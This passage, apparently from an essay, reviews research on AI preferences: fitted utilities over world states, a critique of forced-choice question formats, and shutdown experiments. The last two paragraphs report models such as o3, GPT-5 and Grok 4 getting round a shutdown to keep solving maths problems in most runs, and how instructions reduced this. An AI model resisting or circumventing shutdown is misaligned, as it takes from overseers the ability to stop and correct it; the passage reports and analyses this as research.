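Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used a much wider range of outcomes in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They took pairs from 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, asked models which of the two they preferred, presented each pair in both orders, and fitted a utility to every outcome. The larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance, but the fitted utilities still don't predict many of the choices.

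The fitted utilities seemed to show that some models valued lives in certain countries above lives in others. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell objected in 2025 that findings like this depend heavily on the format of the question. If a model must answer "A" or "B", it has no option for valuing two lives equally, so a slight leaning towards one answer looks like a preference. The absence of cycles doesn't rule this out, because a stable answering habit can also be transitive.

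Shutdown experiments test how models behave rather than what they say they prefer. Thorstad discusses a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown and carried on in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

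A preference for finishing problems can't explain these results alone, but one utility function over instructions and outcomes could. A new instruction changes the model's circumstances because the model learns from it what its user wants. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the request explained that they should allow the shutdown by continuing to ask for the next problem. At least some of the earlier resistance may therefore have come from confusion about the task. A utility function fitted to the models' choices would have represented that confusion as a preference to keep running.
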